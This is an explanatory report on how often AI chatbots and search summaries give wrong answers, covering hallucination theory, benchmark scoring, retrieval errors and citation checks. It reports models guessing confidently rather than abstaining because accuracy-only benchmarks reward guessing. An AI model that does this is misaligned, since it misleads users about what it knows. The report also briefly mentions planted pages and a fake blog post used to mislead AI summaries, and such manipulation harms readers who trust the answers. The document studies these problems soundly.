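# How reliable AI answers are on history, schoolwork and news, and whether they leave people misinformed

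## How AI systems answer factual questions and why some answers are wrong

Many people now ask artificial intelligence (AI) systems everyday factual questions, such as what happened in the news, when a war began, how to do a homework problem or whether a shop opens on Sunday. These systems use large language models, which are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next word. Published error rates for their answers range from a few per cent to 90 per cent, depending on the questions, the product, the date and the definition of an error. An error rate alone does not show how many people end up believing something false.

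People get AI answers from chatbots and from AI summaries in search engines. A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude or Microsoft's Copilot, answers questions in conversation, with or without a web search. An AI summary is an AI-written answer that a search engine places above its ordinary results; Google calls its version AI Overviews. People choose to open a chatbot, but an AI summary can appear for anyone who searches.

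The best recent figures on chatbot use for news come from the Digital News Report, an online survey run by the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford. The university says the 2026 survey reached almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the report, found that 10% of respondents use chatbots for news weekly, up from 7% a year earlier. The figure is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and only 1% of respondents call AI their main source of news. The growth came largely from Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe. The trade publication Press Gazette pointed out that use for news is not rising in the UK and the US. Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions about a story, 35% get the latest headlines, and a third ask whether a news source is reliable.

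AI use for other purposes is more common. The Reuters Institute found that the share of people in six markets who used generative AI tools for any purpose in a given week rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) cites an Ipsos survey in which 46% of Americans reported using AI tools to look for information. Both numbers are more than a year old and probably too low now. Such surveys also miss people who read an AI summary without realizing it was one.

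### Answering from memory and answering from retrieved pages

A model answering from memory relies on tendencies it learned in training and has no file of facts to look up. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes a huge collection of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. If a user asks the trained model when the Berlin Wall fell, "1989" gets nearly all the probability, because a great many documents put that year next to those words. If the user asks when a village footbridge opened, the model still produces a year, but the probability is spread thinly over dozens of candidates. The program picks one and moves on to the next token,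 and the finished sentence reads as smoothly as the one about the Berlin Wall.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. People or automatic graders rate its answers, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, describes two weaknesses that result from this training. The model's knowledge stops at the date its training text ends, called the knowledge cutoff, and training for helpfulness produces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to think. Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call thinking or reasoning.

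Retrieval means fetching web pages or documents and giving them to the model before it answers. The product, or the model inside it, first determines whether to search at all. It then turns the question into one or more search queries, collects the results, extracts passages that look relevant and adds them to the model's input. The model still writes its answer by predicting one token at a time, and the product attaches links. AI summaries work roughly this way, while a chatbot may or may not. The model can still draw on what it learned in training, so an answer with links can mix that material with information from the pages, and the reader cannot tell which is which.

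Studies of these answers count several things as failures. A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no basis in its sources. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. A reply of "I don't know" would be an abstention, an answer in which the model says that it does not know or declines to answer. An unsupported claim is a statement that the cited source does not back, whether or not the statement is true. For example, a chatbot might say that a pharmacy opens on Sundays and link to a page that lists only weekday hours. The claim would be unsupported even if the pharmacy does open on Sundays. A stale answer was once correct but no longer is, like last year's bus fare after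 the price has gone up.

### Why rare facts go wrong

Kalai and colleagues, three of them at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood. Their explanation of why hallucinations happen, which covers both how models are trained and how they are scored, has become the usual starting point for discussing the subject.

On training, they begin with a generous assumption, that the text contains no errors at all. The model will still produce some. The proof goes by way of a simpler task. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them plausible errors, and the job of marking each one as valid or not. Any language model can do this job after a fashion: mark a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability (one divided by the number of plausible errors). Writing a valid statement is in a sense harder than recognising one,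 and the authors make that exact:

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible errors. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the probability those statements have in real text. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. Spelling follows patterns, so a good model sorts correct spellings from errors almost perfectly, and the bound is near zero. With a stranger's birthday there is no pattern to learn, so the model sorts right dates from wrong ones with an error rate of about one half. Doubling that gives a bound close to one. The |V|/|E| term lowers the bound only slightly, because each person has 364 wrong birthdays and only two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know".

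"Why Language Models Hallucinate" estimates how much of what people ask about is like the stranger's birthday by counting facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Suppose the data contains ten mentions of birthdays, eight of them Albert Einstein's and one each for two people whose obituaries ran in a local paper. The birthdays mentioned only once make up 20% of the mentions. In a large sample, Alan Turing's "missing mass" estimator treats that share as the chance that the next mention will concern someone who has not come up yet. A model that imitates the text will give dates for such people about as often as the text does, but without any basis for them. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The full theorem lowers this minimum slightly, by about one percentage point with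 a billion training examples, plus δ, a measure of the model's miscalibration.

The model may still get the dates right for the people in the obituaries, since it can memorise a date from a single obituary. The number of these people matters because it helps estimate how many other people the text left out.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the reworked version published in *Nature*, contrasts birthdays with the capitals of countries. Capitals appear often in the training data, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that references don't fit this pattern well. Authors, publishers and CVs all repeat the titles of books and articles, so models should get them right, yet invented references are a prominent kind of hallucination. They suggest that a neural network is worse than a database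 at storing exact titles. They also note that models copy errors from their training text, and that some miscount the letters in a word because they process tokens instead of letters. One-off facts therefore account for part of the problem, and the theory does not establish how large a part.

The theorem doesn't make hallucination unavoidable in a finished product either. A program that answered only from a fixed list of questions and answers or a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, says that a model can abstain. Chatbots seldom do, and the reason still needs explaining.

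### Why models guess instead of abstaining

The other half of the argument is that tests encourage wrong answers by rewarding guesses. Developers compare models on standard sets of questions called benchmarks, and most benchmarks report accuracy, the share of all questions a model answers correctly. A model that answers "I don't know" gets zero, the same as for a wrong answer. A blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at best.

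OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and did not answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and did not answer 52%. The older model ranks higher on accuracy alone, though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested a filter for reducing errors. Each of four leading models from late 2025 answered the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and abstained when its two answers disagreed. Judging by the published scores, wrong answers from Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from about 28% to about 9% of questions. Its accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61%, because the filter removed some correct answers too. The other three models showed the same trade-off. A developer who chooses models by accuracy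 would therefore reject the filter. When the question itself stated the penalty for an error, models did better with the filter than without it.

### How the argument has held up

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the claim about one-off facts by building training sets in which they controlled how often each fact appeared. They first trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of one-off facts rose from none to all, the share of invented facts rose from about zero to about 50%. Calibration also got worse, and the theorem subtracts miscalibration, so a less than one-for-one rise in invented facts is consistent with the theorem. They then trained small language models on made-up biographies. In one of these models, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training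 cut invention by roughly 40%. In two versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, the reduction was 8 to 10% and came only if the repetition happened early. The mechanism looks real, but all of these models are far smaller than anything behind a chatbot in 2026, so the size of the effect in commercial products is still a guess.

Guo and Li (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*. They prove that if a model has perfect training data but too little memory to store every fact, the most efficient use of that memory gives high confidence to some falsehoods as well as to facts. Forgetting or abstaining would be less efficient. This proof also assumes an idealised setting.

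The largest models seem to have stored far more facts than they can produce on request. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the missing name or date and had it supply the rest. To see whether it could recall the fact, they asked plain questions in four versions, two of them reversed. For example, one version might ask where Oasis played their first gig, and a reversed version which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The standard for recall was strict, since a model had to get all four versions right most of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but, without thinking, failed to recall 25 to 33%. Rare facts were almost as likely as popular ones to be stored but much less likely to be recalled.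 With thinking, models recalled 40 to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly.

This does not refute Kalai and colleagues, because developers probably favour Wikipedia when they assemble training text, and few of its facts are likely to appear only once in that text. But it does make a wrong answer about an obscure battle weak evidence that the right answer was missing from the model's training text. *Blind Men and the Elephant (2026)* tested models on 1,094 questions about little-known facts with more than one documented account. The three strongest models gave no verified answer in less than 3% of cases. Much more often, they gave one account and left out the others, which matters particularly for history.

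The evidence on guessing is more mixed. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told eleven leading models that the penalty for a wrong answer would be as much as 100 times the reward for a right one. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and still got more than 10% wrong. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that an extra instruction telling models to use their own confidence to avoid the penalty had almost no effect. Training was more effective. When Mohamadi and colleagues built the penalty into the rewards for a small model learning mathematics, its wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75%, but it declined to answer about a third of the problems.

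By contrast, the four models in the *Nature* study did abstain more as the stated penalty rose, although under the higher penalties they would have scored better by never answering. The difference may be due to the questions, which were obscure trivia in the *Nature* study and mathematics, medicine and science problems in the work of Mohamadi and colleagues. Models do have a usable signal of their own uncertainty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior (2026)* found that the confidence of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, tracked its error rate closely, but that the model kept answering until its confidence dropped to about 39%.

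So rewards affect how often models guess, and models could abstain more than they do. None of these experiments tests whether accuracy tables led developers to build models that guess. Kalai and colleagues infer this from the incentives, which is plausible but so far unconfirmed.

### Errors that retrieval leaves or adds

A page that gives the correct date is more reliable than a model's vague recall. Retrieval should therefore help most with the rare facts that models learn poorly in pretraining, but it also introduces new kinds of errors.

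The search may return a poor source. A question about a tax deadline can bring up a forum post as easily as the tax office's page, and the model bases its answer on whatever it receives. The risk is greatest in data voids, which are topics with little reliable material online. Shao lists two further hazards, sources that contradict each other and pages planted to mislead the system. Satire can also cause errors, even when nobody means to mislead. In February 2025, Google's AI Overviews cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Checking whether the source supported the claim would not have caught the error, because the page existed and the summary matched it.

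An AI system can also mix information from old and new pages. Suppose a user asks about a government minister a week after a reshuffle. The system retrieves one article that names the new minister and another, from the spring, that describes the old minister's plans. The model, trained on data from before the reshuffle, is also more likely to produce the old minister's name. The answer may then credit the new minister with the old minister's plans, combining details from two real sources into a claim that was never true.

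A model can also misread its input, following a familiar association even when the words in front of it rule that answer out. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with web search turned off. The researchers described a scientist in terms that fitted two people, added a fact that ruled out one of them, and had the model choose. The question contained the deciding fact, but the model had to know from memory which person it ruled out. In the paper's illustration, the physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", which leaves Enrico Fermi, but the mention of relativity makes the model more likely to choose Einstein. Across 2,925 questions and eight setups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ran from 2.5% to 37%. Many of the errors occurred even though the model answered correctly when asked about the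 deciding fact separately. Models make the same mistake on everyday questions, and many, when told that a car wash is 50 metres away, advise walking there, although the car has to be there too. The study did not test retrieved pages, but a model seems liable to misread a "not" in a pasted news article in the same way, because the article is also text in the input.

Finally, the error may come from the user's question. A false-premise question assumes something untrue, for example by asking why an event happened when it did not. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, generated more than 60,000 plausible names for things that do not exist, such as a "Dock Hill miners' strike", and asked six small open models about them. The models treated the thing as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what the name meant, which presumes that there is something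 to explain. Rates for individual models ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 to 73.3% for Gemma 3, and the models that accepted fewer fictions also tended to decline more questions about real things. Larger models, including leading commercial ones, did not reliably avoid the problem. These models were answering from memory. A search might expose the fiction by finding nothing, or it might return pages about a real strike with a similar name, which would give the model true details to attach to an event that never happened.

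### From a wrong answer to a misinformed person

A wrong answer misinforms someone only if a product gives it, the person sees it and believes it, and nothing corrects it afterwards. Most published error rates measure only how often products give wrong answers.

Readers don't always see the errors in AI answers. People scroll past AI summaries, or may stop reading before they reach the mistake. The Reuters Institute notes that Google withholds AI Overviews from certain searches about breaking news but shows them for background questions about the same events. Whether readers believe an error they see depends on what they already know and how much they trust AI. Trust is much higher among people who use chatbots for news than among those who do not.

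People may learn that an answer is wrong from a linked source, another person or later events. In the Reuters Institute's 27-market data, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through to the original source. That suggests a little over two in five users do so, though people may not report their habits accurately. The correction can also come too late. Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer about its fares for bereaved travellers, which led to a legal case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

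The share of answers that leave a reader misinformed depends on several rates multiplied together. As an invented example, suppose that an AI system gets 10% of questions wrong, readers take in the wrong part 80% of the time, they believe half of what they take in, and a quarter of those who believe it later learn that it was wrong. Then 3% of answers leave a reader misinformed. Treating the steps as independent probably makes this estimate too low, because models do worst on obscure facts, where readers are also least likely to notice a mistake or come across the right answer later.

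## Measuring how often answers are wrong

An error rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers. To calculate one, researchers choose which questions to ask, which product to test, what counts as wrong, and how to treat a model that declines to answer. These choices can make the same model's error rate several times higher or lower, so a published rate means little unless the reader knows what they were.

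### Product, unit and repeats

Researchers often test a model through its developer interface, which lets a program send questions to the model directly. The app that most people use adds its own instructions and may search the web first, so its answers can differ. Search greatly improves accuracy on short factual questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 1,000 such questions without search or other tools, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 55% right. With tools switched on, scores were nearly perfect. This is close to the best case for search, because the question writers had already found web pages with the answers.

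For long answers, researchers must also decide whether to count the answers that contain an error or the individual claims that are false. If each answer contains ten claims and each claim has a 3% chance of being false, about 26% of answers will contain at least one false claim, assuming the errors are independent. The same chatbot could then fairly be reported as having an error rate of 3% or 26%.

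Counting errors per response instead of per item can reverse a ranking. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, had five models write code and checked whether the packages they named exist. (A package is ready-made code that programmers install by name.) GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented packages per package named, at 5.0%, but the lowest rate per response, at 2.2%. The per-response rate was low mainly because the model returned no usable code for 31.5% of requests, and an empty response can't contain an invented package.

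Chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer one day and a wrong one the next. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the answers by hand. Repeating a very large test matters less, because lucky and unlucky answers largely cancel out in the average. Jackson, Keating and colleagues ran a 6,000-question test ten times on a sample of models for *AA-Omniscience* (2025), and the overall scores hardly changed. Small tests give less precise results. If a chatbot gets 12 of 100 questions wrong, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from about 7% to 20%.

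A model's average accuracy can be stable while people who ask a single question still get wrong answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) describes a consistency test that Google DeepMind built for this reason. It has 544 easy prompts in 136 families of four, and models answer each prompt repeatedly. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the top twelve models score between 99.3% and 100% if one success is enough. When every answer has to be right, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, passes 92.4% of the easy families.

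The best model's chance of getting any single answer wrong is much lower than the one in thirteen that Rojas infers for easy questions, because one wrong answer fails a whole family. If a family required 20 correct answers and errors were random, an error rate of 0.4% per answer would be enough to produce the 92.4%. The actual failures are concentrated in questions about what a picture shows, rather than spread at random.

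### Scoring abstentions

Suppose that two models answer the same 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 38 wrong and abstains on 2. Model B gets 55 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 35. Researchers could publish any of these scores:

| Score | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 60% | 55% |
| Wrong overall | wrong ÷ all questions | 38% | 10% |
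| Correct among attempted | right ÷ (right + wrong) | 61% | 85% |
| Wrong among those not answered correctly | wrong ÷ (wrong + abstained) | 95% | 22% |
| Net score | 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions | 22 | 45 |

Model A scores higher on accuracy but worse on every other measure. Model B is the better choice for a reader who can look elsewhere after an "I don't know", because it gives about a quarter as many wrong answers and only slightly fewer right ones.

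Jackson and colleagues call the fourth score the "hallucination rate". Model A's 95% means that when it fails to give the right answer, it nearly always gives a wrong one instead of abstaining, but the figure is easy to misread as the share of all its answers that are wrong. The denominator leaves out every question the model got right, so a model that gets most questions right can have a high rate while making few errors. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' test, Claude Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. It therefore answers about 12% of all questions wrongly, but its hallucination rate is more than 50%.

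Conversely, a model with almost no factual knowledge can get a very low hallucination rate by declining to answer nearly every question. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rates on the same leaderboard, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that probably declines to answer most of the test, is next at 8%.

Real models differ as much as A and B do. In the tests by Haas and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 99% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 only 36%. Gemini's accuracy was much higher, at 55% against 19%, although the two models were right about equally often when they did answer (56% and 54%). Gemini also gave wrong answers to 44% of all questions, against 16% for Claude. Haas and colleagues rank models by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Gemini leads by 56 to 28 on F1, but would lead by only about 12 to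 3 on the net score.

The instructions in a test also affect how often models abstain. Jackson and colleagues tell models that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Most chatbot users give no such instruction.

### Errors by the grader

Graders compare each answer with an answer key, and the key can be wrong. Churilov at first looked up package names in lists from 2025, which lacked newer packages. Early versions of the study also counted some correct code as invented, because a package can be installed under one name and used under another. When Churilov checked the names in the same answers against the live registries in November 2026, every model's error rate fell by about a fifth.

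The measured error rate also depends on how strictly the grader applies the answer key. One question in SimpleQA asks how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The answer in the key is 2,111,578, and 2,111,532 counted as wrong under the original rules. Haas and colleagues added an acceptable range to the key for questions like this one. That change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score from 56.5 to 58.4.

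Large tests usually rely on an AI judge, a language model that grades the answers of another model. Suppose that a judge catches 90% of wrong answers but also flags 5% of correct ones, and that it reports an error rate of 12%. If the true rate is *t*, then

0.90*t* + 0.05(1 − *t*) = 0.12

which gives *t* = 0.07 ÷ 0.85, or about 8%. Nearly two in five of the answers that the judge flagged were in fact correct.

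The distortion depends on how accurate the tested model is. If the true error rate is 40%, the same judge would give an estimate of 39%, but if the true rate is 2%, the estimate would be 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. Judges that were adequate for the models of 2024 may therefore not be accurate enough to test better ones.

To correct a rate in this way, researchers need a sample graded by people that shows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. Jackson and colleagues tried four models as judges and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because its grades agreed best with human ones. Monperrus (2026) tested judges on what models had written about his life, and the best reached an F1 score of 0.93 at spotting known hallucinations. F1 combines the share of hallucinations a judge catches with the share of its flags that are right. A score of 0.93 is good, but researchers can't tell from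 it how many correct answers the judge would flag in a test where errors are rarer.

### What the general benchmarks contain

OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024, when models had become too good at older trivia sets. Haas and colleagues at Google found wrong answers in its key and many repetitive questions. For example, 119 of its 4,326 questions are about when Colombian municipalities were founded. SimpleQA Verified, their 1,000-question version, removes near-duplicates, corrects or drops faulty questions and balances the topics. A typical question is how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride basketball team in the 2017–18 season.

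Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, designed AA-Omniscience to reflect professional use, for which obscure trivia is a poor guide. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. The questions are meant to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. For example, models must give the heating value of coal coke in million British thermal units per ton, to one decimal place. They answer without search.

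When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Only three of 36 models got more questions right than wrong, and the best net score was 4.8. GPT-5.5 has since reached an accuracy of 57%, and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 67% in a later snapshot. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on version 1.1, which is more impressive still because that version leaves out questions that had become too easy, and removing them lowered most models' scores.

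*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a broader set of tests from Google. One part has questions to answer from memory, each with an answer in Wikipedia, and another has questions to answer with web search. The other two test whether models stick to a document they have been given and whether they can answer questions about images. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives launch scores for three leading models of late 2025:

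| Model | From memory | With search | From a document | About images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% | 44.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% | 39.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro's overall score of 68.8% is the plain average of its four results. Hacks/Hackers concludes that even the best AI gets facts wrong about a third of the time. That is too pessimistic for someone who types a question into a chatbot with search, because the average includes image questions, and Gemini failed more than half of them. The gap between models is also much smaller with search. Claude Opus 4.5 trails Gemini 3 Pro by 46 points when answering from memory and by 11 points with search.

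### Why hard questions overstate everyday error

If every model scores 99% on a test, the test is useless for telling them apart, so test designers remove easy questions. This raises the error rate even though no model has become worse. Suppose people ask a chatbot 1,000 everyday questions and it gets 30 wrong, an error rate of 3%. A designer then drops the 850 questions that every leading model answers correctly. All 30 errors are among the 150 questions that remain, so the chatbot's error rate on the test is 20%.

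All of the benchmarks above involve some selection of this kind. For the memory part of FACTS, Google began with questions that reflect the interests of many users but kept only those that models found hard, so the final set isn't a sample of everyday use. In their last step, Haas and colleagues dropped 73 questions, nearly 7% of the set, because all of the leading models got them right, and this lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score from 58.4 to 55.6.

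The way questions are selected can also favour some models over others. When choosing among similar questions, Haas and colleagues preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the original, while o4-mini, which was not used in the selection, scored 2.9 points higher. This preference probably explains some of the difference.

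Test questions are also easier than everyday ones because experts write them clearly and include everything the model needs. Lou and Shin (2026) make this argument about law in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*. People without a lawyer bury the important facts in a long story, leave some out and assume legal rules that don't exist. When Lou and Shin rewrote a sample of law exam questions to imitate these faults, all three models they tested scored lower. They also cite Yang and colleagues (2025), who found that models given incomplete requests silently filled in the missing details 41% of the time.

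Factual benchmarks also tend to avoid questions whose answers change. The memory part of FACTS includes only facts that are permanent or tied to a date, such as who was US president in 1995, so it doesn't measure how often answers about things like this year's benefit rates are out of date. So the error rate for clear questions about well-known, settled facts is probably far below what the hard tests suggest, but those tests are a poor guide to questions that are vague or about current rules.

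### Testing with invented names

PhantomBench, Jung and Gonen's set of invented names, avoids the problem of faulty answer keys. Its names have no correct description, so any model that describes one is hallucinating. Jung and Gonen made names such as the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" by recombining parts of real ones, then discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Of the names they rechecked with a web search, 4.6% might exist, but removing those did not change the findings.

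Asking what an invented name means, instead of whether it exists, roughly doubled the error rate of the small models. For Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, the same change raised the rate for technical terms from 6% to 42%. Jung and Gonen also read 64 responses in which a model had abstained from describing the invented thing, and found false information about something else in 11 of them. One response disclaimed any knowledge of a "Delta Air train crash" but then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport.

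These results also bear on questions about real subjects. Across models and question types, how often models abstained on invented names correlated strongly with how often they abstained on rare real ones (0.78), but only weakly with how often they abstained on common ones (0.31). A model that makes things up about an imaginary festival is therefore also likely to make things up about a small real one. Search reduces the problem. Jung and Gonen noticed that the consumer versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude often abstain after a search finds nothing.

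### Subjects and languages

Error rates for different subjects usually come from different tests, so the table below gives a rough idea of scale, not a ranking. The law figures come from Dahl and colleagues (2024), as cited by Lou and Shin.

| Subject | Models and date | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert knowledge in six fields | Claude Fable 5.2 without search, late 2026 (Artificial Analysis) | Wrong answer, out of all questions | about 12% |
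| Obscure facts | Gemini 2.5 Pro without search, 2025 (Haas and colleagues) | Wrong answer, out of all questions | 44% |
| Law: US federal court cases | GPT-4 and Llama 2, 2024 (Lou and Shin) | Hallucination about a case | 58% and 88% |
| Medicine: invented terms | Four small open models, 2026 (Jung and Gonen) | Any response except an abstention | 47% to 90% |
| Software: package names | Five models, April 2026 (Churilov) | Package that does not exist, out of all packages named | 3.6% to 5.0% |

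The law figures are mainly of historical interest because both models are several generations old. The medical figures come from questions designed to trap models, so they don't show how often a chatbot gives bad advice about a real illness. They do show that specialised training doesn't guarantee reliability. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, accepted invented medical terms about half as often as the general version, but BioMistral, a medical version of the Mistral model, accepted them 76% of the time, compared with 67% for the original. The software rate is low partly because most requests call for popular packages, whose names models usually get right.

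All of these tests are entirely or mostly in English. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the set of tests that includes AA-Omniscience as primarily English-language, and the company measures performance in other languages separately. A fair comparison of languages would put the same questions to the same model in each of them, which tests written for one language don't do. Alansari and Luqman (2026), in *HalluScore*, put 827 Arabic questions to 17 models and had people grade the answers. They chose most of the questions because models had trouble with them, so a high error rate on HalluScore would not prove that a model is worse in Arabic than in English. They also record separately the answers that get the main point right but add a made-up fact, which a simple right-or-wrong mark would miss.

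The evidence is better on how much reliable text each language offers to models and search systems. *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) used software to search 316 language editions of Wikipedia for passages supporting 1.7 billion statements from Wikidata, its companion database. Five languages supplied 63% of the passages, and the 200 smallest editions together supplied less than 3%. Even when an edition had a page on the subject, the software found support for 79% of facts in well-covered languages but only 36% in poorly covered ones. Part of that gap arose because the software overlooked more of the existing passages in the smaller languages. Still, a chatbot answering in one of those languages has much less text to learn from and retrieve, so it probably makes errors more often.

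### Where rates have fallen since 2024

The clearest improvement is in recalling difficult facts. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, answered 34% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 55% correctly a year later. On AA-Omniscience, the model with the best net score in November 2025 gave wrong answers to about 31% of questions. The best in late 2026 gave wrong answers to about 12%, on a harder set of questions. Abstaining more often cannot alone explain this drop, because the share of questions answered correctly rose from 36% for the earlier model to 79% for the later one.

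The rate of invented package names has fallen only for some models. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues found that open models, which anyone can download, invented 21.7% of the packages they named. Churilov tested one newer open model, DeepSeek V3.2, which had a rate of 4.8%. Commercial models averaged 5.2% in 2024, with a best result of 3.6%, and the four that Churilov tested in 2026 ranged from 3.6% to 5.0%. The slight improvement among commercial models may not be real, because Churilov's stricter checks removed false alarms that could also have inflated the 2024 rates.

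Progress on questions about invented things is similarly uneven. When Jung and Gonen asked what a made-up technical term meant, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered as if the term were real 33% of the time, and the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash did so 42% of the time. When they asked for the date of a made-up event or other named thing, the rate fell from 38% with the older model to 14% with the newer one.

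## Checking whether cited sources support an answer

Readers usually don't know the correct answer in advance, but they can often check the sources an AI links to. A link helps only if the page supports the answer, and even then the answer can be false. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes an experiment by Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast. Germain published a blog post about a South Dakota hot-dog-eating championship that never took place and ranked himself first. A day later, Google listed him first among tech journalists known for competitive eating and mentioned his made-up win.

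Conversely, an unsupported claim can be true. In spring 2026 an AI Overview named AXS as a place to buy tickets for the Coachella music festival. That may well be right, but the pages the Overview cited mentioned only other sellers.

Sometimes an AI answer contradicts a correct source that it links to. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google said there was no record of his induction, but it linked to the organisation's own site, which lists him. In other cases the sources are unclear or inconsistent. An AI Overview said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987, but it opened in 1986. The overview linked to a Facebook page with no date, a travel blog with inexact information and a Wikipedia article that gave both years.

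### How researchers compare claims with pages

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that Liu and colleagues audited commercial AI search engines in 2023 and found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences in their answers. A sentence is hard to judge as a whole when the source supports, say, three of its four facts, so newer studies often split answers into single facts.

The most detailed study of this kind is by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. The three researchers, at Washington University in St. Louis, had a language model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, do the work in two steps. Grok first broke each AI Overview into claims that state one fact and make sense on their own. A summary about the 2026 draft of the National Football League yielded 13 claims, among them the dates, the starting time of the first round and separate claims for three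 of the four television channels. Grok then compared the claims with the text of the cited pages and gave each claim one of five labels:

| Label | Claim in an AI Overview | What the cited pages contained | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | The same statement | 84.6% |
| Vague | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m. | The date and starting time, and when the 2025 ceremony ended | 4.4% |
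| Ambiguous | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film | 2023 on one page, 2024 on another | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | Artemis II orbits the Moon | The spacecraft loops around the Moon without entering orbit | 2.7% |
| Omitted | Coachella tickets are available on AXS | Other sellers, but not AXS | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues count "clear" and "vague" claims as supported and the rest as unsupported.

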